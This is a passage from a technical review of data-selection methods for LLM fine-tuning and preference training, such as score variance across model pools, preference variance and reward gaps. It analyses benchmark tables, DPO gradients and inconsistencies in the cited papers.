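| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.800 | 5.019 | 80.8 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5 | 4.731 | 5.125 | 75.7 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1 | 6.913 | 6.625 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.5 | 6.850 | 6.781 | 84.7 | 83.0 |
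| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 5.806 | 6.544 | 77.8 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5 | 5.981 | 6.625 | 77.5 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 | 6.856 | 7.138 | 83.6 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.5 | 6.981 | 7.371 | 83.6 | 82.4 |

For three of the four students, changing the sign to negative raised the MT-Bench score in both comparisons. The average change across all eight comparisons was +0.29 points. On Arena-Hard, four scores rose and four fell. High separability was therefore an advantage on MT-Bench when used alone, but a disadvantage when combined with difficulty and stability.

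These two findings can both be true, because a criterion can help by itself and add nothing useful to two others. But a high weight on difficulty combined with a negative weight on separability selects prompts that most models in the pool answer badly, and those prompts show little sign of a skill that only some models have. If prompts that separate models were especially useful for training, removing them shouldn't have helped so often.

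The training losses also don't fit well with the idea that the student is encountering unfamiliar skills. In all eight pairs, the loss was lower with the positive weight, for example 0.335 against 0.399 for Qwen2.5-3B with a stability weight of 1. The answers to high-variance prompts were therefore easier for the students to predict, which may be because they contain more standard material, such as lists and installation commands.

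The weights that CrowdSelect finally uses aren't in any of the matched pairs, because Li and colleagues didn't try 1, −1 and 2. Their chosen weights gave the best Arena-Hard score of the nine sets for three students, and the best MT-Bench score for one. For the other three students, weights of 1, −1 and 1.5 gave the best MT-Bench score. They chose the weights using the same two benchmarks they report final results on, and the best of nine noisy scores tends to overstate how well a method works.

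### Conflicting figures in the paper

Some of the paper's results for Llama-3.2-3B are inconsistent. The main results table gives the combined method 5.125 on MT-Bench and 80.6 on Arena-Hard, but the appendix lists these scores, and the same Arena-Hard interval, under the weights 1, −1 and 1.5. For the stated weights of 1, 1 and 2, it lists 4.613 and 82.1. The paper claims a 12.3% improvement for this student, which is the gain from the best earlier method's MT-Bench score of 4.562 to 5.125. With 4.613, the improvement would be 1.1%.

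The combined result for Qwen2.5-3B appears to mix two rows of the appendix. Its Arena-Hard score of 79.9 matches the stated weights, but its MT-Bench score of 6.625 matches the weights 1, −1 and 1.5. The appendix gives an MT-Bench score of 6.288 for the stated weights. The results for the two instruct models agree with the appendix, including the paper's headline result for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 7.103 on MT-Bench and 85.5 on Arena-Hard.

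Two appendix tables also disagree on that student's Arena-Hard scores. One gives 80.0 for low separability and 77.9 for high separability, while in the other the scores and their intervals are swapped. The main results table agrees with the first version, which is used above. If the second is correct, high separability scores higher on Arena-Hard for three of the four students under full fine-tuning, and the average difference changes from −0.2 to +0.9 points.

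An ablation meant to show what each part of the method contributes has a similar problem. Its Arena-Hard scores are 74.6, 72.9 and 76.8 for the three criteria used alone, and 85.5 for the full combination. The single-criterion scores are identical to the LoRA results, but the combined score comes from full fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning and clustering, the single criteria score between 81.8 and 82.6, so combining them adds about 3 points rather than 10. The ablation also shows that leaving out any one criterion lowers the score by at most 2.0 points on Arena-Hard and 0.3 on MT-Bench.

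### Selecting by the divergence of one model's answers

*Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, published in April 2026, provides a better-controlled test of a related idea. The method samples five answers per prompt, at a setting that makes the choice of words more random than usual. It represents each answer by a vector *v_k* of length 1 and calculates their spread as

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert v_k - \bar{v} \rVert^2$$

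where *K* is the number of answers and *v̄* the average vector. This is the formula for separability with vectors in place of scores. A second quantity, *I*(*x*), is the share of the spread that lies outside its main direction. It is near zero if the answers differ in only one way, for example from short to long, and higher if they differ in several. The method works best with a score of 0.6*D* + 0.4*I*. It sorts the prompts into 1,000 clusters and takes the top scorers from each in proportion to the cluster's size.

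The researchers selected 10,000 examples from each of three datasets and trained two students, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, on each selection. They tested the students on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and programming, and averaged the results over five training runs. Selection beat random choice in all six combinations of dataset and student, by 2.3 to 6.5 points. Every method used the answers already in the dataset, so the random baseline was not handicapped in the way that complicates the CrowdSelect results.

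However, selecting by spread alone didn't work. With Llama 3 8B and a dataset of 52,000 examples, selection by *D* alone averaged 43.75 and by *I* alone 43.88, both worse than random choice at 46.06. The full score averaged 50.85. The paper's examples suggest that *D* fails because a prompt can score high when the model phrases the same idea in five different ways. These results show that a large spread is not in itself a sign of good training material, but since *D* ignores quality, selecting by separability could still work.

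The method is also sensitive to its settings. With 200, 500 or 2,000 clusters instead of 1,000, the average dropped to between 45.2 and 46.2, about the same as random choice. With ten answers per prompt instead of five, it dropped to 45.7. This second drop is odd because more answers should give a better estimate of the spread. The researchers suggest that extra samples add stylistic noise. They also acknowledge that answers can diverge because a prompt is ambiguous.

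Prompts chosen using one model's answers were nearly as good for training another. When Qwen2.5 generated the answers for scoring and Llama 3 was the student, the average fell only from 50.85 to 50.19. With the roles reversed, it fell from 69.06 to 68.63. This supports using other models' answers in selection, since a criterion doesn't necessarily fail because it ignores the student.

### Coverage and difficulty

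Pandia and colleagues found lower accuracy in subsets that differed more from the full dataset. They measured the difference by sorting the training examples into clusters and comparing each cluster's share of the subset with its share of the full data. Subset size may explain part of this correlation, because the calculation included subsets ranging from 1% to 75% of the data, and small subsets tend to be both less representative and less effective. The researchers leave open whether poor coverage causes the lower accuracy.

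They also tested coverage as a selection method, which makes as many clusters as there are examples to select and takes one example at random from each. On the three question-answering datasets, this did about as well as random choice. They then trained OLMo 2 7B on small subsets of 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a mixture of many kinds of tasks. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a set of reasoning problems called BBH, and the programming benchmark HumanEval.

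| Selection | MMLU, 1% of data | MMLU, 25% | BBH, 1% | BBH, 25% | HumanEval, 1% | HumanEval, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variability | 61.6 | 61.9 | 7.5 | 47.9 | 14.9 | 30.6 |
| Highest perplexity | 61.6 | 61.7 | 11.5 | 48.3 | 6.5 | 31.4 |
| Random | 60.9 | 61.7 | 47.4 | 48.2 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| Coverage | 61.6 | 62.6 | 48.6 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 40.2 |

Training on all the data gave 62.2, 48.5 and 45.9. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds the text. Variability is the standard deviation of one model's confidence in the correct answer over successive passes through the data, which makes it more similar to separability than perplexity is. At 1% of the data, the share of prompts that CrowdSelect keeps, selecting by perplexity or variability sharply lowered scores on BBH and HumanEval, while selecting at random or by coverage did not. BBH requires an exact match, so the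 students may have lost the expected answer format as well as some ability. At 5%, the BBH score for variability recovered to 49.7, slightly above the 48.8 for random choice.

A selection method can also combine clusters with a ranking, as CrowdSelect does. Pandia and colleagues tried taking the example with the highest perplexity from each cluster instead of a random one. This didn't help, and with small subsets it sometimes reduced accuracy. They didn't try ranking by variance across models.

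CrowdSelect's 10 clusters are much coarser, with an average of 10,000 prompts in each, so the 100 selected from a cluster can still be very similar. Li and colleagues also tried more clusters with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With 20 clusters, high separability scored 6.591 on MT-Bench and 85.2 on Arena-Hard, while random selection scored 6.607 and 82.8. With 30, high separability scored 6.725 and 83.3, and random selection scored 6.721 and 83.2.

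## The case for widely spread scores in preference training

SFT does not train the student on the bad answers that gave a prompt its high variance. DPO needs both a good answer and a bad one, and a prompt with widely spread scores supplies both, so separability is more directly useful in preference training. Li and colleagues recommend it for preference alignment, though not for this reason.

### A clear winner and a clear loser

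The highest and lowest scores in a set are always at least two standard deviations apart. If the reward scores fit the Bradley–Terry model, a variance of 1 therefore guarantees a gap of at least 2, which means at least an 88% chance that a rater would prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. A variance of 4 raises this to 98%. With 19 answers, the gap can't exceed about 6.2 standard deviations, so a prompt with a variance of 0.01 has a gap of at most 0.62. Even a label comparing its best and worst answers would be wrong at least 35% of the time.

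The absolute level of the scores matters less in DPO than in SFT, because DPO trains on the difference between two answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that this difference can be enough even if both answers are weak. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The results matched those of Tülu 3, which starts from the same base model but relies on much stronger models, such as GPT-4o, for its training data. This supports building pairs from a stronger and a weaker model, but the experiment didn't test whether prompts with a larger gap work better.

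It also matters less which models wrote the good answers. On P2 in the example table, the weakest model scores 9 and the strongest scores 1. If those scores are right, the two answers make a good pair, even though the weaker model wrote the better one. On P3, the only bad answer comes from model C. If C failed because it hit a length limit, a pair that uses its answer trains the student to avoid a fault it may not have.

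### What determines the size of a DPO update

The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a change to the student's weights raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. For one pair of answers, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,(1-p_\theta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad p_\theta = \sigma\big(\beta[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)$$

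The bracket gives the direction that makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. *p_θ* is above ½ if training has so far favoured the preferred answer, and below ½ if it has favoured the rejected one. The factor 1 − *p_θ* therefore gives more weight to pairs that the student still ranks wrongly. This factor is ½ for every pair at the first step. With β at 0.1, it is about 0.47 once the student has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one.

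The reward model's scores determine only which answer counts as preferred. They don't appear in this formula, so at the first step a pair with scores of 9 and 1 has the same weight as a pair with scores of 5.1 and 5.0. The factor 1 − *p_θ* can even support the opposite selection rule. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues for pairs with a small gap between the student's own implicit rewards, β*h*(*y*), because these pairs produce stronger gradients.

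The benefit of a large reward gap appears when labels can be wrong. Suppose a rater prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ with probability *q*. Averaged over the two possible labels, the gradient is

$$-\beta\,(q-p_\theta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

At the first step, *p_θ* is ½, so the average update is proportional to *q* − ½. If the answers are equally good, half the labels push the student in each direction, and the updates cancel out. Under the Bradley–Terry model, *q* − ½ is 0.23 for a reward gap of 1 and 0.45 for a gap of 3. Wider gaps add little because the maximum is 0.5.

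PVar is the average of (*q* − ½)² over pairs of answers from one model. It therefore measures how strongly the labels on a prompt agree about the direction of the first update. Score variance measures something similar, but it keeps growing after the label is practically certain.

### The bound from preference variance

Guo and colleagues connect PVar to the gradient with a theorem. For a prompt *x*, they show that

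$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x) \rVert \le C \cdot \text{PVar}_\theta(x)^{1/3}, \qquad C = 8\beta\,|y|\,\gamma$$

where |*y*| is the maximum length of an answer and γ limits how strongly a small change in the weights can alter the student's raw outputs. PVar_θ uses the student's implicit rewards instead of an outside reward model. The proof has five steps:

1. The gradient is an average over pairs of answers drawn from the student. Swapping the answers in a pair reverses the sign of the bracket, so pairs with *p_θ* = ½ cancel out.
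2. Choose a threshold *c*, and separate the pairs whose *p_θ* lies within *c* of ½ from the rest.
3. The pairs close to ½ nearly cancel, and contribute at most 4β|*y*|γ · *c*.
4. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean, the other pairs make up at most PVar/*c*² of the total. They contribute at most 4β|*y*|γ · PVar/*c*².
5. A smaller *c* lowers the first limit and raises the second. Their sum is smallest at *c* = (2 · PVar)^(1/3), where it is about 7.56β|*y*|γ · PVar^(1/3). The theorem rounds 7.56 up to 8.

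The theorem limits how large the gradient can be when PVar is low, but it doesn't guarantee a large gradient when PVar is high. The limit also falls slowly, from 0.63*C* at the maximum PVar of 0.25 to 0.10*C* at a PVar of 0.001. And a large gradient can be harmful. If the reward model strongly prefers long answers, a prompt whose answers differ mainly in length will have a high PVar, and training on it will mostly make the student wordier.

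A more serious problem is that the proof samples both answers from the student and treats one as preferred without using preference labels. When training starts, the student equals the reference model, so every *p_θ* is ½ and PVar_θ is zero. The theorem then implies that the gradient is zero for every prompt, but DPO on labelled pairs does change the student at the first step.

The label-averaged formula gives a more relevant limit. At the first step, the average gradient is at most β · √PVar times the root-mean-square size of the bracket, where PVar is calculated from the reward model's scores. This limit holds only if labels are drawn with probability *q*. If the higher-scoring answer always counts as preferred, as in most of the experiments by Guo and colleagues, a tiny score gap produces the same first-step weight as a large one. Low-PVar prompts can then cause sizable updates in fairly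 arbitrary directions.

A second theorem is meant to account for differences between the student's implicit rewards and those of the outside reward model. It adds an error term to PVar that includes twice the largest disagreement between the two sets of rewards on any answer. A disagreement of one point makes this term at least 2, eight times the highest possible PVar. Reward scores often differ by several points, so the resulting bound is almost useless for choosing prompts, and the case for PVar has to rest mainly on the experiments.

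### Reward variance and the student's own answers

The theorem adapts an earlier result from reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The gradient for a prompt is the average of (*r* − *r̄*)∇log π_θ(*y* | *x*), where *r* is an answer's reward and *r̄* is the mean reward on that prompt. If every answer gets the same reward, each term is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

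Guo and colleagues credit Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) with showing that the gradient vanishes when reward variance is low. They also cite Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), who found in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reward variance can matter more than the reward model's accuracy. A reward model could rank every pair of answers correctly but give them such similar scores that the student improves very slowly.

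Reward variance uses the same formula as separability, without PVar's logistic function. But both theories concern answers sampled from the model being trained, and a prompt can have high separability even if that model's own answers to it never vary.

This makes the theoretical support for separability indirect. The argument about unreliable labels still applies to pairs from a pool, because two answers of clearly different quality are easier to label correctly regardless of which model wrote them. The argument about the student's own range of answers does not apply, because the worst of 19 answers may come from a model of 1.5 billion parameters and contain errors that the student would never make. Making such an answer less probable may hardly change what the student writes.

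### Training on prompts with high preference variance

Guo and colleagues tested PVar with two students, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They sampled five answers per prompt, scored them with a Skywork reward model, and trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. They compared the half of the prompts with the highest PVar, the half with the lowest, and a random half. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, both in percent.

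| Student | Prompts | AlpacaEval, top | AlpacaEval, random | AlpacaEval, bottom | Arena-Hard, top | Arena-Hard, random | Arena-Hard, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 31.0 | 30.7 |
| Llama | Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| Mistral | UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 | 19.6 | 17.7 | 18.8 |
| Mistral | Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 | 20.4 | 18.0 | 16.7 |

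The top half beat the random half in all eight comparisons, by an average of 1.9 points on AlpacaEval and 1.7 on Arena-Hard. The paper reports a standard error of 1 to 2 points for each score, so most of the individual gaps could be noise. It is more convincing that all eight gaps favor the top half, which also came first when the researchers repeated the experiment with β at 0.01. The comparison is fairly demanding because a random half shares about half its prompts with the top half.

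The experiment can't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of clearer pairs. Among five answers to a high-PVar prompt, the best and worst usually have very different scores, so their label is more likely to be right. Guo and colleagues take the faster fall in training loss on the top half as a sign of more efficient learning. But each subset's loss is measured on its own pairs, and clearly different answers are easier to tell apart, so the loss would probably fall faster even if the student learned nothing more useful.

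They also compared PVar with ranking prompts by reward gap, defined here as the largest difference between any two of the five scores. This time they trained only the Llama student, using two other datasets and reward models of three sizes. The table again gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Prompts | Reward model | Top half by PVar | Top half by reward gap | Bottom half by PVar |
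|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8B | 35.1 | 34.7 | 35.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 3B | 35.8 | 33.7 | 34.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 1B | 36.4 | 35.3 | 33.8 |
| WebGPT | 8B | 35.4 | 34.9 | 33.7 |
| WebGPT | 3B | 36.3 | 34.6 | 33.6 |
| WebGPT | 1B | 35.2 | 34.3 | 34.1 |

Selecting prompts by PVar did better than selecting them by reward gap in every comparison, by an average of 1.1 points. According to the paper, PVar's lead widens with the weakest reward model, but the lead was largest with the 3B model on both datasets. Training on the prompts with the largest reward gaps did only 0.4 points better on average than training on those with the lowest PVar.

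Separability takes all the answers into account, as PVar does, but like the reward gap it has no upper limit, so one very bad answer can raise it a lot. It is therefore hard to predict from these results whether separability would do as well as PVar or as poorly as the reward gap.

### The best tenth of UltraFeedback

For their most striking claim about PVar, Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest PVar, using the dataset's existing pairs. They compared this with training on all the pairs, making two passes through the data in each case.

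| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Top 10% by PVar | 34.3 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| All the data | 32.5 | 36.4 | 28.8 |

The paper describes UltraFeedback's labels as human, but they came from GPT-4. The experiment therefore shows that the method might reduce the number of machine labels needed, but the paper's claim about human annotation remains untested.

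The smaller set did at least as well as the full one, although the differences are again close to the standard error. The experiment didn't include a random tenth of the prompts for comparison. Since random subsets often do about as well as full datasets in SFT, this result alone can't show that PVar chose the right prompts.

The experiment is still relevant to separability because the answers came from UltraFeedback's pool of models, not the student. But PVar was calculated from the student's own five answers, so a closer test would rank the same prompts by the spread of scores across the pool and train on the same pairs.

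The saving also depends on whether people or the reward model label the final pairs. Calculating PVar requires generating and scoring five answers to every candidate prompt. If people label the pairs, discarding 90% of the prompts first could save a lot of money. If the reward model labels them, the labels are already available once PVar has been calculated, so selection saves only training time.

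### Preference training with CrowdSelect

Of the work covered here, only CrowdSelect directly tests variance across many models in preference training. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts with high and low separability using DPO and two related methods, SimPO and ORPO. SimPO uses the average log-probability of each answer's tokens instead of a comparison with a reference model. ORPO also needs no reference model and combines preference training with SFT in a single stage.

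| Method | MT-Bench, random | MT-Bench, low | MT-Bench, high | Arena-Hard, random | Arena-Hard, low | Arena-Hard, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.463 | 6.431 | 6.418 | 74.2 | 76.1 | 78.5 |
| SimPO | 6.950 | 6.518 | 7.043 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 79.7 |
| ORPO | 6.412 | 6.525 | 6.431 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |

On Arena-Hard, selecting for high separability gave the highest score with all three methods. It beat random selection by 4.3 points with DPO, but by only about 1 point with SimPO and ORPO. The SimPO result is especially uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the high-separability score runs from 74.3 to 86.2. On MT-Bench, high separability did better than low separability only with SimPO. In SFT, by contrast, high separability had an advantage on MT-Bench but none on Arena-Hard.

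The results don't clearly support the advice to prefer separability for alignment. With DPO, separability was the best of the three criteria on Arena-Hard but the worst on MT-Bench. Models trained on high-difficulty prompts scored 6.768 on MT-Bench and 77.3 on Arena-Hard, and those trained on high-stability prompts scored 6.818 and 76.2.

The paper doesn't explain how the pairs were built. If the best answer was paired with the worst, high-separability prompts had a built-in advantage because their labels were clearer. The advantage would be smaller if the rejected answer was drawn at random. The baseline is also uncertain, because in the SFT part of the same table the "Random" column gives the untuned student's figures. This raises doubts about what the column contains for the other methods.

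### Larger gaps with a perfect scorer

Removing labelling errors directly tests whether large reward gaps help only because they reduce those errors. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, a study by Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues for the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, assumes an oracle reward model, whose scores are correct by definition. It calls pairs with a large reward gap easy and pairs with a small gap hard.

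Training on easy pairs consistently worked better, particularly for smaller base models. This held for DPO, reward model training, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset. The advantage also persisted when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates.

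This strengthens the case for wide gaps because an oracle makes no labelling errors, so the benefit of a wide gap can't come from preventing them. Easy pairs must have some other advantage. Perhaps the difference between a very good and a very bad answer contains more features worth learning. However, the study selects pairs by the gap between two answers, and a prompt with high separability is only likely to yield pairs with wide gaps.

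*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reached a similar conclusion, but measured difficulty using reference models instead of reward gaps. Filtering out overly difficult examples gave better results than standard DPO. But training a 7-billion-parameter student on examples ordered by 3-billion-parameter models worked less well, so an example's suitability seems to depend on the student. This is a reason for caution about separability, which ranks prompts the same way for every student.

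### High-variance prompts in a production system

Meta has used score variance to select prompts for chatbots with millions of users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After SFT and a small amount of DPO, each version trained further on answers it generated itself. Meta first used a variant of DPO for this stage and later switched to GRPO.

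The developers wanted to concentrate on prompts that were hard for the current model. Choosing those with the lowest average reward didn't work well, because the reward model systematically gave longer conversations lower scores. Roleplay and romantic prompts ended up with four times their normal share. The developers therefore scored several answers to each prompt and favoured prompts whose scores had high variance, reasoning that hard prompts produce answers with a wider range of quality.

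Reward scores include an arbitrary constant that can distort a prompt's mean score but not its variance. GRPO provides another reason to use variance. It rewards each answer according to how far its score exceeds the average for the same prompt, so a prompt whose answers all score the same has no effect on the model.

Nie and colleagues don't report testing whether selection by variance improved the model. They did test other choices by giving different models to random groups of users for a week. Taking prompts from conversations with the latest model, rather than earlier models, raised the activity of engaged users by 10.6%. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, but each differed from its predecessor in several ways. They also list low-scoring prompts among those selected for training, so selection apparently still depended partly on the mean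 score.

Relying heavily on reward scores is risky. Version 12 beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to the reward model for user conversations, but engaged users' activity fell by 2.9%. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the reward model and doesn't connect it with prompt selection. Still, selecting for high variance favours prompts on which the reward model distinguishes strongly between responses, and some of those distinctions will be wrong.

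### When random selection does as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a more elaborate way of choosing preference pairs. They used online DPO, in which the current student answers a batch of prompts, a judge labels pairs of its answers, and the student trains on the labeled pairs before answering the next batch. The answers are therefore on-policy, meaning they come from the student itself.

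Their active method first picks the prompts with the highest entropy, which it estimates as

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(m)} \mid x\big)$$

where *M* is the number of answers sampled. Entropy is high when the student spreads its probability over many possible answers. As defined here, it also tends to be higher for long answers, because the log-probability adds up over all the tokens. From the chosen prompts, the method takes the pairs with the largest difference in the student's implicit rewards. The baseline picks pairs at random.

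Across three tasks and several students and judges, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. It had the higher rate in all six comparisons that used judges from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The table shows how often the trained student beat its own starting version, averaged over three training runs. The judge that labelled the training pairs also decided which version won.

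| Task | Student | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

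Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable student's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn well from random pairs. Another possible reason is the DPO gradient. A large implicit reward gap means that the student already strongly favours one answer. If the judge prefers the same answer, *p_θ* is well above ½ and the pair has little weight in training. Much of the method's budget therefore goes to pairs from which the student may have little left to learn.

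Active selection protected some students from collapse. On the harmlessness task, with the safety reward model Beaver as the judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.55 points on seven standard benchmarks under random selection and gained 0.06 under active selection. But with a weak reward model on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.42 points under active selection and gained 1.11 under random selection. Win rates can hide such failures. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver, the student eventually returned only empty answers, while its win rate rose above 70%.

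These results are stronger evidence against active selection in general than against separability. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on students with up to 7 billion parameters. That method measures the uncertainty of the student's wording and the student's own implicit rewards, whereas separability measures the spread of outside quality scores.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active method and 9 seconds with random selection. Ranking prompts by separability takes almost no computation if a dataset already contains the scores, as Magpie-100K-Generator-Zoo does. For new prompts, someone must first generate and score answers from every model in the pool, and a gain of a point or two over random selection may not justify the extra computation.

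## The case for closely matched scores in preference training

A wide gap between two answers makes the label reliable, but it can also leave the student little to learn from the pair. Suppose a user asks for a packing list and mentions a baby. If one answer is a good list and the other breaks off after two items, almost any student that has been through SFT already favours the first. The student can learn more from two good lists when only one allows for the baby. That pair is also closer to the choices the student makes when it writes its own answers, because a competent student seldom stops after two items.

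The gradient supports part of this argument. In DPO, every pair starts with the same weight, so obvious pairs lose weight only after training has begun. In SimPO, the weight is also 1 − *p_θ*, but *p_θ* depends on the student's own probabilities from the start:

$$p_\theta = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)\,] - \gamma\big), \qquad \ell(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here ℓ(*y*) is the average log-probability of an answer's |*y*| tokens, and γ is the target margin for the preferred answer. With β at 2 and γ at 1, a pair whose answers have the same average log-probability per token starts with a weight of 0.73. If the preferred answer already leads by 1 per token, the weight is 0.27. Under SimPO, a pair that the student already ranks correctly therefore has less influence on training from the first step.

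High variance may also be a sign that a prompt is unclear and should be dropped. An unclear prompt invites different readings, and answers to it will vary in quality for that reason alone. Both arguments favour low separability, the opposite of what Li and colleagues recommend for preference alignment.

### Low variance in a pool of 17 models

*AIR* (He et al., April 2025) is the most direct test because it measures variance across different models' answers, as CrowdSelect does. It used 17 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, including the student, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had been through SFT but not preference training. For each prompt, *AIR* took five answers, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct grade them from 0 to 9, and calculated the variance of the grades. It trained the student with DPO on prompts with a variance of at most 1.5, between 1.5 and 3, or above 3.

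The low-variance group did best on every benchmark, with an advantage of 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. It also scored 2.2 points higher on average than a set of prompts that two language models had both given top marks for quality. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did the grading instead, the low-variance group again did best on every benchmark except Eurus, a collection of coding, mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following tests.

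He and colleagues also built a combined recipe one step at a time, using 14,000 pairs at each training step. The average in the table covers five benchmarks, with MT-Bench scores converted to a 100-point scale.

| Step | Average | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Student before DPO | 34.03 | 13.8 |
| DPO, grading two answers together | 40.37 | 30.2 |
| Grading each answer alone | 42.15 | 33.8 |
| Only pairs with moderate gaps | 42.60 | 33.8 |
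| Only pairs with high scores | 43.96 | 35.4 |
| Mixing the student's answers with other models' | 44.61 | 36.8 |
| Only low-variance prompts | 45.68 | 38.9 |

The last step added 1.07 points. This comparison is useful because the previous set was the same size but had no variance filter, whereas the three-group experiment had no random baseline.

Much of the difference between the three groups may come from the gaps between paired answers. With five scores, the variance is at least a tenth of the squared range, so a gap of 4 means a variance of at least 1.6. Answers to the same prompt in the low-variance group are therefore never more than 3 points apart. In the high-variance group, the best and worst answers are always at least 4 apart. In a separate experiment on pairs, gaps of 2 or 3 did better than gaps of 4 or more, by 5.42 points on average and 11.8 on Arena-Hard. They also did better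 than gaps of 1, by 1.29 points on average.

The pool of models raises another doubt, because Phi-3-mini's answers averaged 3.59 while every other model's averaged between 5.45 and 7.13. Four answers that score 7 and one that scores 3.59 have a variance of 1.86, enough to keep a prompt out of the low-variance group. If the five models were drawn at random, Phi-3-mini answered 29% of the prompts. Gemma 2 27B also scored lower than the 2-billion-parameter version, and its answers were more than twice as long, which suggests that it often failed to stop. Many high-variance prompts may therefore resemble P3 in the example table, where one model fails and the others do well. The experiment is good evidence against training on such prompts, but weaker evidence against training on prompts that really separate strong models from weak ones.

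### Low variance with a high mean

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts by the mean score of their answers as well as the variance. It uses 19,579 UltraFeedback prompts, each with four answers from that dataset's pool. In the main experiments, an answer's score is its similarity to GPT-4o's answer to the same prompt, as measured by a model that represents texts as vectors. The one-third of prompts with the highest variance form one group, and the mean score divides the rest into two groups of equal size. The preference labels for training still came from UltraFeedback.

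The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent.

| Training data | Llama 3 8B, SimPO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Mistral 7B, SimPO | Mistral 7B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.95 | 3.95 | 4.30 | 4.30 |
| Random third | 4.90 | 13.47 | 4.77 | 6.82 |
| Low variance, high mean | 25.24 | 17.73 | 5.79 | 6.65 |
| Low variance, low mean | 5.17 | 11.55 | 5.20 | 7.20 |
| High variance | 4.23 | 8.59 | 5.03 | 6.86 |
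| All | 17.54 | 18.19 | 5.32 | 6.81 |

With SimPO on Llama, the two low-variance regions are 20 points apart, while the low-variance, low-mean region and the high-variance region differ by less than 1. This suggests that the mean quality of the answers accounts for most of the difference. Results with other scorers strengthen that inference. When the researchers recalculated the regions with ArmoRM's scores, low variance with a high mean reached 27.59, low variance with a low mean 4.43, and high variance 5.22. With GPT-4's grades, the figures were 16.28, 4.41 and 4.96. Low variance with a high mean did best each time, but with these two scorers low variance with a low mean did slightly worse than high variance.

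An ablation complicates this reading. Training on the third of the prompts with the highest mean, regardless of variance, gave only 4.82, and training on the third with the lowest variance gave 6.30. These results suggest that neither criterion helps much without the other. But prompts with high means tend to have low variance, so the highest-mean third probably shares many prompts with the region that scored 25.24, which makes the large gap between their results odd.

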